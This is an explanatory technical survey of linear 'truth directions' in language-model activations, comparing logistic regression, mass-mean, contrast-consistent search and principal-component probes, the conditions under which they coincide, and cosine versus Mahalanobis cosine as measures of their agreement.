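# Agreement of truth directions across probing methods, random seeds and language models

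## What is a truth direction, and why might different methods find different ones?

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's activation space along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers look for such directions because language models sometimes output false statements even though their internal states distinguish those statements from true ones. A reliable truth direction would give researchers a way to check what the model has encoded without relying on its output alone. Several methods produce a candidate direction. Agreement among them is some evidence that the direction is a real feature of the model, but if they disagree, each candidate may reflect its method as much as the model.

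A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France", or its false counterpart "The city of Paris is in Australia", into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Activations here come from the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, work mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They read the activation at the last token, the full stop, because each position in such a model receives information only from earlier positions, so the last one can draw on the whole sentence.

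Each statement thus becomes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe, about the simplest classifier one can fit to such points, consists of one vector w with as many entries as the activation h. It gives each statement a score s = w · (h − μ), where μ is the average activation, and classifies the statement as true if the score is positive and false if it is negative. If the probe also works on statements outside its training set, then w, rescaled to length one, is a candidate truth direction.

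Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Later, in 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on language-model activations to predict whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such classifiers failed to handle the word "not". This raised the suspicion that the classifiers had learned some property that only correlates with truth in the training sentences.

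### The shared datasets

Marks and Tegmark (2024) put together the statements in *The Geometry of Truth* with this suspicion in mind, and much of the later work reuses them. Each dataset has one template and one topic, and the datasets differ a lot from each other.

| Dataset | Template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | the same with "is not in" | 1,496 |
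| Spanish-English translations | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." | 354 |
| Negated translations | the same with "does not mean" | 354 |
| Larger than | "x is larger than y." | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | "x is smaller than y." | 1,980 |
| City conjunctions | "It is the case both that [statement] and that [statement]." | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | "It is the case either that [statement] or that [statement]." | 1,500 |

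The construction rules out some simple shortcuts. Every city appears once with its real country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the whole statement is true 50% of the time.

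The negated datasets are the most useful for distinguishing a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks plausible text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the probability the model assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. For the negated versions the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is the most probable next word even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked plausible text would therefore do well on the plain statements and worse than chance on the negated ones.

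On most of these sets, wording alone reveals little about whether a statement is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on word sequences instead of activations. After training on cities and their negations, it scored 0.50 (chance) on negated translations, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of LLaMA-2. The number comparisons are the exception. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the corresponding probe on the 13-billion-parameter model did almost as badly, with an accuracy of 0.07. A failure to transfer between those two sets may therefore only mean that the probe tracked wording.

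"Truth" here means factuality. Marks and Tegmark set aside honesty, correct question answering and obedience to instructions. They also do not try to distinguish true statements from widely believed ones, which would be impossible with facts this simple.

### Why a single answer is not guaranteed

A training set of 80% of the cities statements has about 1,200 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a plane can separate the points under almost any labelling, even a random one, and so can many slightly tilted versions of that plane. Testing on new statements rules out most of these planes but usually leaves more than one. Each probing method in effect picks one direction from those that fit, and logistic regression, mass-mean probing and contrast-consistent search use different rules to pick it.

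A direction that separates true statements from false ones may also represent something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. In simple statements about cities, the true ones also pair closely associated terms, so a direction for truth, for association or for any blend of the two would separate the data. Training on true/false labels can distinguish these directions only if the training set includes statements where truth and association differ.

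Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of observations. The paper illustrates this with a coin that comes up heads with probability θ, which can be estimated accurately from enough flips. If a computer instead simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is above zero, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. No number of flips can distinguish the two, and a better estimation method would not help because the problem is in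 the model.

The best-known result of this kind in machine learning is about recovering the hidden factors behind a dataset without labels. For pictures of simple shapes, these factors might be position, size and colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no unsupervised method can single out the true factors without assumptions about both the model and the data.

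The intuition is a rotation. Suppose two independent factors each follow a standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Turn the axes by 30 degrees and the cloud looks just the same, but each new axis is now a mixture of both factors. Someone who sees only the data has no grounds for preferring the old axes to the new ones. For factors that don't follow a bell curve, the proof first stretches each one until it does, then rotates with a matrix that has no zero entries, then undoes the stretching. The new factors have exactly the distribution of the old ones, yet a change in any single old factor moves all of the new ones. (If the data are a purely linear mixture, factors that are independent and not bell-shaped can be recovered, as Hyvärinen and colleagues explain. Locatello and colleagues allow nonlinear mixtures, where that escape closes.)

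The same work trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run). On average, method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed explained the rest.

The theorem applies only partly to truth directions, because it is about recovering all the factors from unlabelled data. Logistic regression and mass-mean probes use truth labels, which the theorem excludes. Contrast-consistent search has no truth labels, but it too relies on an assumption about the data, that exactly one statement in each pair is true. The warning that a good fit doesn't by itself make an answer unique still applies.

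### What real models and data might do

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, and that some methods may naturally find the right solution. Whether they do is a question of practical identifiability, which is whether methods arrive at a single answer when people run them on real models and data, regardless of what theory guarantees.

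Training can consistently find the same directions even when its general objective favours none, but this agreement can disappear on a slightly different dataset. One example comes from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Rotating those numbers doesn't change the general training objective, yet a popular variant, the β-VAE, consistently ends up with about one factor, such as an object's size or position, per number. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, attribute this to a simplification in the usual implementation that favours the directions in which the images vary most. In the standard datasets, those directions happen to line up with the factors. When the researchers altered each image slightly but left the factors intact, the leading autoencoder methods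 failed to separate the factors, while a method of a different type did as well as before.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for why training would produce a linear code for truth. They suggest that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that registers the first falsehood can better predict what follows. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They then trained small transformers on sequences containing two facts, either both correct or both filled in at random. The networks first memorised the facts and only later developed a linear separation between true and false, so a truth direction can arise without being built in. But "true" in this toy setting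 just means "frequent in the training data", and a doubling of a very low rate in news text is weak evidence about pretraining data in general. The argument also doesn't imply that a large model has only one such direction.

Evidence about whole representations is mildly encouraging. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) found that the representations of off-the-shelf pretrained models are nearly identifiable, up to a linear ambiguity that a further statistical step could resolve. This doesn't establish whether a single direction inside a language model is identifiable.

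*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of self-supervised learning, distinguishes relative identifiability, where two trained models match each other, from absolute identifiability, where they match the ground truth. Comparing probes with one another can only establish relative identifiability, because every method might converge on a direction that tracks what is widely believed rather than what is true.

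### Four senses of agreement

One way two methods can agree is by labeling the same statements true and the same statements false. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this, because two probes that are each right on 90% of statements can still disagree on up to 20% of them.

Two probes can also agree in direction, meaning that the angle between their vectors is close to zero. If the directions are identical, both probes assign the same score to any given statement, so their verdicts must match. But probes can return identical verdicts and still point in very different directions. If the activations in a dataset don't vary along some direction u, adding any multiple of u to a probe changes no score. The same is nearly true of directions along which the activations vary very little.

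Agreement on a subspace is looser than agreement on a direction. Two vectors at a wide angle may still lie in the same plane, and the plane may be what is stable. *Truth is universal*, a summary of work that Bürger and colleagues published in 2024, describes a case in which true and false affirmative statements separate along one direction and true and false negated statements along another, with both directions in a two-dimensional subspace found in several model families. Someone comparing only the two directions would report a disagreement.

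Finally, two directions can have the same effect on the model's output when researchers add them to its activations. Directions that classify statements similarly can still differ in this effect. Marks and Tegmark took directions from the cities dataset and used them to push LLaMA-2-13B towards treating false translations as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the false statement just like a true one. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77, though the two kinds of probe classify the translations about equally well.

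Different directions can also have the same effect on a model's output, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. When a small vector v is added to an activation, the output changes by roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding v + v₀ has roughly the same effect as adding v, and so do infinitely many other vectors formed this way. In their experiments, two methods of extracting a vector for the trait "truthfulness" produced vectors with a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) of 0.08 in a Llama model and −0.32 in a Qwen model, but the difference in the resulting text was negligible.

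The algebra is sound, but J changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to drop out for all of them. The experiments are harder to interpret because two vectors that barely change the output would also look equivalent, and an automatic classifier of generated text is a crude measure of truthfulness.

### What can vary

Two extractions of a truth direction can differ in the method, the random seed, the training statements, the layer, the prompt around the statement, and the language model. Most studies vary one or two of these and hold the others fixed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for instance, compared four kinds of probe on the same statements and found that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, with mass-mean probes reasonably close. Poulis and colleagues used one kind of probe and varied the layer, the difficulty of the task, and whether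 the prompt asks the model to judge correctness.

Researchers already use single truth directions to take measurements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one at layer 49 of the model Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models. On held-out statements, the probability that a true statement scored higher than a false one ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. Those 15 models share an ancestor, so their activations use the same coordinates. Models trained separately do not share coordinates, and their activations may differ in number of dimensions, so the angle between their truth directions is meaningless without a map from one space to the other.

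## How does each method compute its direction, and when must two methods coincide?

Probing methods differ in the information they need to compute a direction. Logistic regression and the two kinds of mass-mean probe need a true/false label for every training statement. Contrast-consistent search and the principal components of pair differences need pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, but the true one doesn't have to be labeled.

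### Methods that use truth labels

Logistic regression (LR) turns a probe's score into a probability. For an activation h, the estimated probability that the statement is true is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and b shifts the threshold. Each true training statement has a loss of −log p and each false one has a loss of −log(1 − p), so a confident mistake produces a large loss. A numerical optimiser adjusts w and b until the average loss stops falling. Researchers often add a small penalty on the length of w. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared seven linear probing methods in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* and fixed the weight of that penalty at 0.001.

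The mass-mean probe needs no optimiser. If μ₁ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones, then

w = Δ, where Δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The labels only sort the statements into two groups, and the spread within each group has no influence on the result.

The whitened mass-mean probe takes that spread into account:

w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how much each coordinate of the activations varies around its class mean and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which statements of the same class differ a lot. The same scores result from rescaling the space until each class spreads equally in all directions (the "whitening") and then taking the difference of means there. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher published in 1936. Its direction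 maximizes the ratio of the squared gap between the class means to the variance within the classes.

Marks and Tegmark whiten only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. On other datasets they use plain Δ, which is sensible because Σ describes only the dataset it came from.

### When logistic regression and whitened mass-mean agree

Marks and Tegmark prove that these two methods give the same direction if the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, both classes have the same covariance Σ, and data are unlimited. The shortest proof goes through the odds. Suppose true and false statements are equally common and their means are θ and −θ. The density of a normal distribution with mean θ is proportional to exp(−½(h − θ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − θ)), so the logarithm of the odds that a statement with activation h is true is

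½(h + θ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h + θ) − ½(h − θ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − θ) = 2(Σ⁻¹θ) · h.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves an expression linear in h. LR assumes that the log-odds equal w · h + b, so with w = 2Σ⁻¹θ and b = 0 it reproduces the true probabilities exactly. These probabilities minimize the average loss, and only this w produces them. Since Δ = 2θ, this w is Σ⁻¹Δ, the whitened mass-mean vector.

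Marks and Tegmark derive this result by first whitening the data, which makes each class a round cloud, so the best direction must run from one centre to the other. Their theorem fixes the length of w at one, but the result is exact only if the length is free, because a length limit in the original space favours some directions over others once the space is rescaled.

The squared terms cancel only when the classes have equal covariance. Otherwise the best boundary is curved, which is the argument *WAQS* (2026) gives for quadratic probes. LR then finds the best flat approximation to that boundary, and the LR direction need not point along Σ⁻¹Δ.

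### A worked example, and why plain mass-mean differs

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. True statements have mean (1, 0), false ones have mean (−1, 0), and both classes are normally distributed with a covariance matrix whose rows are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Each class forms a long, thin cloud stretched in the direction (1, 1).

The mass-mean direction is (1, 0), so a statement's score is its first coordinate. For true statements, the score has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and about 84% of them score above zero.

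The inverse of Σ has rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), each divided by 0.19, so whitened mass-mean and LR both give a direction proportional to (1, −0.9). The mean score of true statements is still 1, but the variance is now 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9² = 0.19, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44. The mean is therefore 2.29 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rises to about 99%. The cosine between this direction and the unwhitened mass-mean direction is 1/√1.81 = 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees, and the two probes disagree on roughly 16% of statements.

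The second coordinate carries no information about truth by itself, since its mean is zero in both classes. But it contains most of the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first removes that noise. The mass-mean direction can't include this correction because Δ has no second component. In a language model, the noise could be another feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction isn't orthogonal to the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark draw this case to show that LR can miss the direction that represents truth even when no other feature correlates with truth.

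Both directions are valid. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) distinguishes a probe's filter, the vector that best reads a concept out, from the pattern, the direction along which the two classes differ. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the activations gives the pattern. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which points in the mass-mean direction. So a cosine of 0.74 between an LR probe and a mass-mean probe would not be evidence that the model has two truth features.

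Sadeghi and Becker also connect the two with a continuous family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how much of the covariance to ignore. In the example it looks like this:

| λ | Direction | Accuracy | Cosine with mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (whitened mass-mean) | (1, −0.90) | 99% | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 94% | 0.91 |
| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 86% | 0.996 |
| infinite (plain mass-mean) | (1, 0) | 84% | 1 |

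The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, the average within-class variance per dimension is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Setting λ to 1 would far outweigh the average variance in the Llama model but have almost no effect in the Gemma model.

### Too few statements: the maximum-margin separator

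The theorem assumes unlimited data, but truth probes usually have so few training statements that a plane can perfectly separate the true ones from the false ones. The LR loss then has no minimum, because once w classifies every statement correctly, scaling it up always moves every probability closer to the right answer and lowers the loss. The length of w therefore grows without limit during training, and only its direction can converge.

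Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss, the direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin separator. This is the plane whose distance to the nearest training point is as large as possible. Once w is long, a correctly classified statement with a score of size m adds about e^(−m) to the loss. A statement with m = 10 therefore adds about 22,000 times as much as one with m = 20, so practically all further movement comes from the few statements closest to the plane.

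This happens very slowly. After t steps, w is roughly ŵ log t, where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, and the error in the direction typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only about halves the error, even though the loss falls a thousandfold. An LR probe trained for an ordinary length of time may still be far from the limit. The limit doesn't depend on the starting point, but it does depend on the optimiser, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam can converge to a different direction. Penalising the length of w leads to the same separator as the penalty shrinks to zero, but generally not when the penalty is fixed.

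The maximum-margin separator depends on the points nearest the boundary, while the mass-mean probes depend on means and covariances, so their directions need not match. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) draws the same contrast between support vector machines, which maximise the margin explicitly, and linear discriminant analysis.

Four points are enough to show how much the methods' directions can differ. Two true statements lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4), and two false ones at (−1, 0) and (−3, −4).

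- The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), because the two points nearest the boundary fix it.
- The mass-mean direction is (1, 1), because the class means are (2, 2) and (−2, −2).
- Whitened mass-mean runs into trouble. Within each class the points differ only along (1, 2), so Σ has no inverse. Letting λ shrink to zero in Sadeghi and Becker's family keeps only the part of Δ at a right angle to that line, which gives (2, −1).
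- The pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for a missing inverse, keeps only the part along the line, which gives (1, 2).

All four directions classify all four points correctly, even though the last two are perpendicular. The same thing happens in a real activation space, where Σ has thousands of rows and researchers estimate it from fewer statements than rows. The term "whitened mass-mean" then doesn't fully specify a direction unless researchers also state how they inverted Σ.

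### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to work without truth labels. It goes as follows:

1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two inputs from it, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". Exactly one of them is true.
2. Record the activation of each input, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".
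3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every h⁺ and the average "No" activation from every h⁻.
4. Compute the probabilities p⁺ = σ(θ · h⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ · h⁻ + b).
5. Choose θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The two inputs differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the word is the easier difference to find. The third step therefore centres each half separately, which removes the average effect of the word. This works only if "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. If "Yes" were always right, centring would also remove the average effect of truth.

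In the loss, the first term is the consistency loss and asks for probabilities that sum to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Both are necessary, as some example values show:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
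| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe that always answers 0.5 would be perfect. Without the consistency loss, so would one that calls everything false.

CCS originally included the confidence loss to rule out the solution that always outputs 0.5, but the loss does more than that. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS on the cities statements in Llama-2-7B and got 99% accuracy with both losses, 98% with the confidence loss alone and 70% with the consistency loss alone. When they instead ruled out the always-0.5 solution by fixing the length of θ and discarding directions in which the data don't vary, the consistency loss alone still reached only 67%.

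They explain that consistency is easy to achieve along any direction in which the activations barely vary, since both probabilities stay near 0.5 whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss pushes θ towards directions with high variance. This usually helps, because the two members of a pair tend to differ strongly in truth, but it also means that CCS favours high-variance directions for reasons unrelated to truth.

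CCS also doesn't determine the sign of its direction. Replacing θ and b with −θ and −b turns every probability p into 1 − p. If p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one, this changes neither loss term, so the method finds a line but not which end of it is "true". Burns and colleagues report the better of the two accuracies. They also describe how to choose the sign without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the side it falls on is the false side. Mallen and colleagues instead use labelled examples and flip any probe that ranks true statements below false ones more often than not. This is only one bit of supervision, but it affects evaluation, because after the flip even a random direction does no worse than chance on the examples used to choose the sign.

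### Principal components of pair differences

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They centred the two halves as before, took the difference d = h⁺ − h⁻ for each pair, and used the top principal component of these differences, which is the unit vector w that maximises the variance of w · d. The method uses no truth labels, and the sign of w is again arbitrary.

Nothing in this recipe mentions consistency, yet a team at the research group EleutherAI showed that it is there implicitly. The variance of a difference is

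Var(w · h⁺ − w · h⁻) = Var(w · h⁺) + Var(w · h⁻) − 2 Cov(w · h⁺, w · h⁻).

Maximising this objective favours directions along which the activations vary a lot and the two members of a pair move in opposite ways. These properties correspond loosely to the confidence and consistency terms of CCS. But a direction with enough variance can score highest even if the two members barely move in opposite ways. When Schouten and Bloem took the cities activations at the full stop, the top component classified 51% of the statements correctly and the second component 97%.

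Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, uses a variant with pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He subtracts the false member's activation from the true member's and takes the top singular vector of the differences without centring them. He proves that the truth labels don't affect this direction, apart from its sign. The singular vectors depend on the differences only through the sum of d dᵀ over all pairs. Swapping the labels within a pair replaces d with −d, which leaves the sum unchanged because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = d dᵀ.

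The proof requires uncentred differences. Suppose two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The top direction is (1, 0), and it stays (1, 0) if the second difference is reversed to (−3, 1). If the average difference is subtracted first, the original differences become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with top direction (0, 1), while the differences after the reversal become (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with top direction (1, 0). Centring true-minus-false differences therefore makes the top direction depend on the labels, and it removes exactly the average difference that the mass-mean probe uses. The centring that Burns and colleagues do avoids this problem because it is based on the words "Yes" and "No", which can be seen without knowing the correct answer.

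Some supervision is still necessary. Vicidomini points out that whoever writes a pair about the Sun has to know which completion is correct, and that people also use labels to set the direction's sign and score the result. Yes/no pairs require only a question with a clear-cut answer. In both cases, the writer has to make sure that truth is the main difference within a pair. Schouten and Bloem found a failure of this kind in COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects. They used a method related to CCS that returns a ranked list of directions. The first direction tracked whether the answer described something pleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

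### Conditions for coincidence

Unlike the labelled methods, pair-based methods use information about which statements belong together. In the earlier example, the two long clouds have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the members of each pair share all their variation apart from truth, their activations are (1, 0) + n and (−1, 0) + n, with the same noise n. Every pair difference is then (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and the top component is (1, 0), the mass-mean direction. If the members have independent noise instead, the clouds and the labelled methods' directions stay the same, but the top component tilts to (1, 0.38), away from the LR direction, and classifies only 77% of single statements correctly.

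CCS agrees with LR when the noise is shared. With b set to zero, the loss depends on θ only through the gap θ · (1, 0) and the spread of θ · n. For a given gap, more spread makes both loss terms larger on average. The direction with the least spread for its gap is Σ⁻¹ times (1, 0), which points along (1, −0.9). CCS and the top component of the differences can therefore be 42 degrees apart on the same pairs, even when both methods work as designed.

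The following conditions are each sufficient for two methods to share a direction, up to sign:

| Methods | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| LR and whitened mass-mean | Both classes are normal with equal covariance, data are unlimited, and LR has no length penalty |
| Whitened and plain mass-mean | Multiplying Δ by Σ changes its length but not its direction, as when each class spreads equally in all directions |
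| LR and maximum-margin separator | A plane separates the training set, and gradient descent runs to its limit |
| Top component of uncentred true-minus-false differences and plain mass-mean | The differences scatter equally in all directions around their average, or don't scatter at all |
| CCS and whitened mass-mean | Pair members share all variation except truth, that variation is normal, b is zero, and the optimiser finds the lowest loss |

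LR matches whitened mass-mean when data are plentiful and the classes overlap, but it matches the maximum-margin separator when data are scarce enough for a plane to separate the classes. A probe trained only on the cities statements has too few examples for Marks and Tegmark's theorem to give any guarantee. Sadeghi and Becker therefore limit their conclusions to directions computed by formula, excluding trained LR probes.

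Even when two methods would mathematically give the same direction, they may be trained on different activations. Mallen and colleagues train their ordinary LR and mass-mean probes on the last token of the prompt, but train CCS on the answer token that follows it. Their version of LR for contrast pairs concatenates h⁺ and h⁻, so its weight vector has twice as many entries as a CCS direction and the angle between the two is undefined.

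## How can the agreement of two directions be measured?

The simplest measure of how far two directions u and v agree is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. CCS and principal component analysis do not determine the sign of the direction they find, so comparisons that involve them should use the absolute value.

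### The chance level of the cosine

In a high-dimensional space, a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. Take two random unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. That vector's squared coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. By symmetry the cosine averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√d, which for d = 4,096 is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three times the typical size as a threshold for significance, because over 99.7% of random pairs stay within it. For d = 4,096, that threshold is 0.047.

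This baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true of probes. A mass-mean vector is a difference between average activations, so it lies mostly along the directions in which the activations vary. If the activations effectively fill only 100 dimensions, two mass-mean vectors fitted to random labels have a typical cosine of about 1/√100 = 0.1. Fitting both probes to shuffled labels and comparing their directions gives a fairer baseline.

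### Why a low cosine can hide agreement

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used 8,192-dimensional activations from Llama-3.3-70B, but estimated that their data had fewer than 200 effective dimensions. The thousands of remaining dimensions hardly affect a probe's scores, but they count fully in the cosine similarity between two probes' directions.

Suppose two probes share a component of length 1 along directions in which the activations vary. Each also has a component of length 3 along directions in which they don't, and these two extra components are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the probes is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although their scores match on every statement.

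A high cosine can also be misleading. Suppose two uncorrelated activation coordinates have variances of 1 and 1,000. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores have a correlation of −0.82 because the second coordinate accounts for most of the variance in both.

Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the data. If C is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity of probes w_A and w_B is

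w_AᵀC w_B / (√(w_AᵀC w_A) √(w_BᵀC w_B)).

This is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores. Probe A gives a statement the score w_A · (h − μ), and probe B gives it w_B · (h − μ). The average product of these scores is w_AᵀC w_B, because C is by definition the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. In the same way, w_AᵀC w_A is the variance of A's scores. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation. (The better-known Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, but it compares data points, not probes.)

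### An example with redundant coordinates

Suppose an activation has two numbers. True statements centre on (1, 1) and false ones on (−1, −1), and each number has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each use only one of the numbers, but both are 99.96% accurate because the class means lie 3.33 standard deviations from zero. The two probes have a cosine of 0, yet they disagree on fewer than one statement in a thousand.

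Each coordinate has a total variance of 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. The covariance between them is 1, because both vary with truth. The Mahalanobis cosine is 1/1.09, or about 0.92.

Another option is to compare the probes' patterns, where a pattern is a probe multiplied by C. The plain cosine between two patterns is equivalent to a cosine between the probes that uses C² in the inner product, which gives even more weight to high-variance directions than using C does.

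| Measure | Matrix between the two vectors | Value for (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | none | 0 |
| Mahalanobis cosine | C | 0.92 |
| Cosine of the patterns | C² | 0.996 |
| Mahalanobis cosine within a class | Σ, the within-class covariance | 0 |

As the last row shows, all of the agreement in this example comes from the difference between true and false statements. Among true statements alone, the two scores are unrelated, because each coordinate has its own noise. So two probes with a high Mahalanobis cosine score statements alike, but they may still be reading separate features that both track truth.

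The Mahalanobis cosine also depends on the dataset. Suppose negation flips the sign of the second coordinate, so that true negated statements centre on (1, −1) and false ones on (−1, 1). The same two probes then have a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.92 on negated statements and 0 on an equal mix of plain and negated statements.

### How well it predicts performance

Ying and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis cosine by training an LR probe on each of several datasets, which ranged from definitions to sycophantic lies, and applying it to the others. For each pair of datasets, they computed the Mahalanobis and plain cosines between the transferred probe and a probe trained on the test dataset. They also recorded the transferred probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC,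 compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Plain cosines were close to zero for most pairs, including one with an AUROC of 0.99.

Simulations with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, few of which carried much variance, gave similar results. The simulated data followed five distributions, from a spherical normal distribution to a skewed one with extreme outliers. R² was 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine, but only 0.012 to 0.553 for the plain cosine.

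Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relation between AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine is nearly linear. Let s be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the Mahalanobis cosine is s/√(4 + s²). Both are S-shaped functions of s that level off at a similar rate, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

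| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Line: 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

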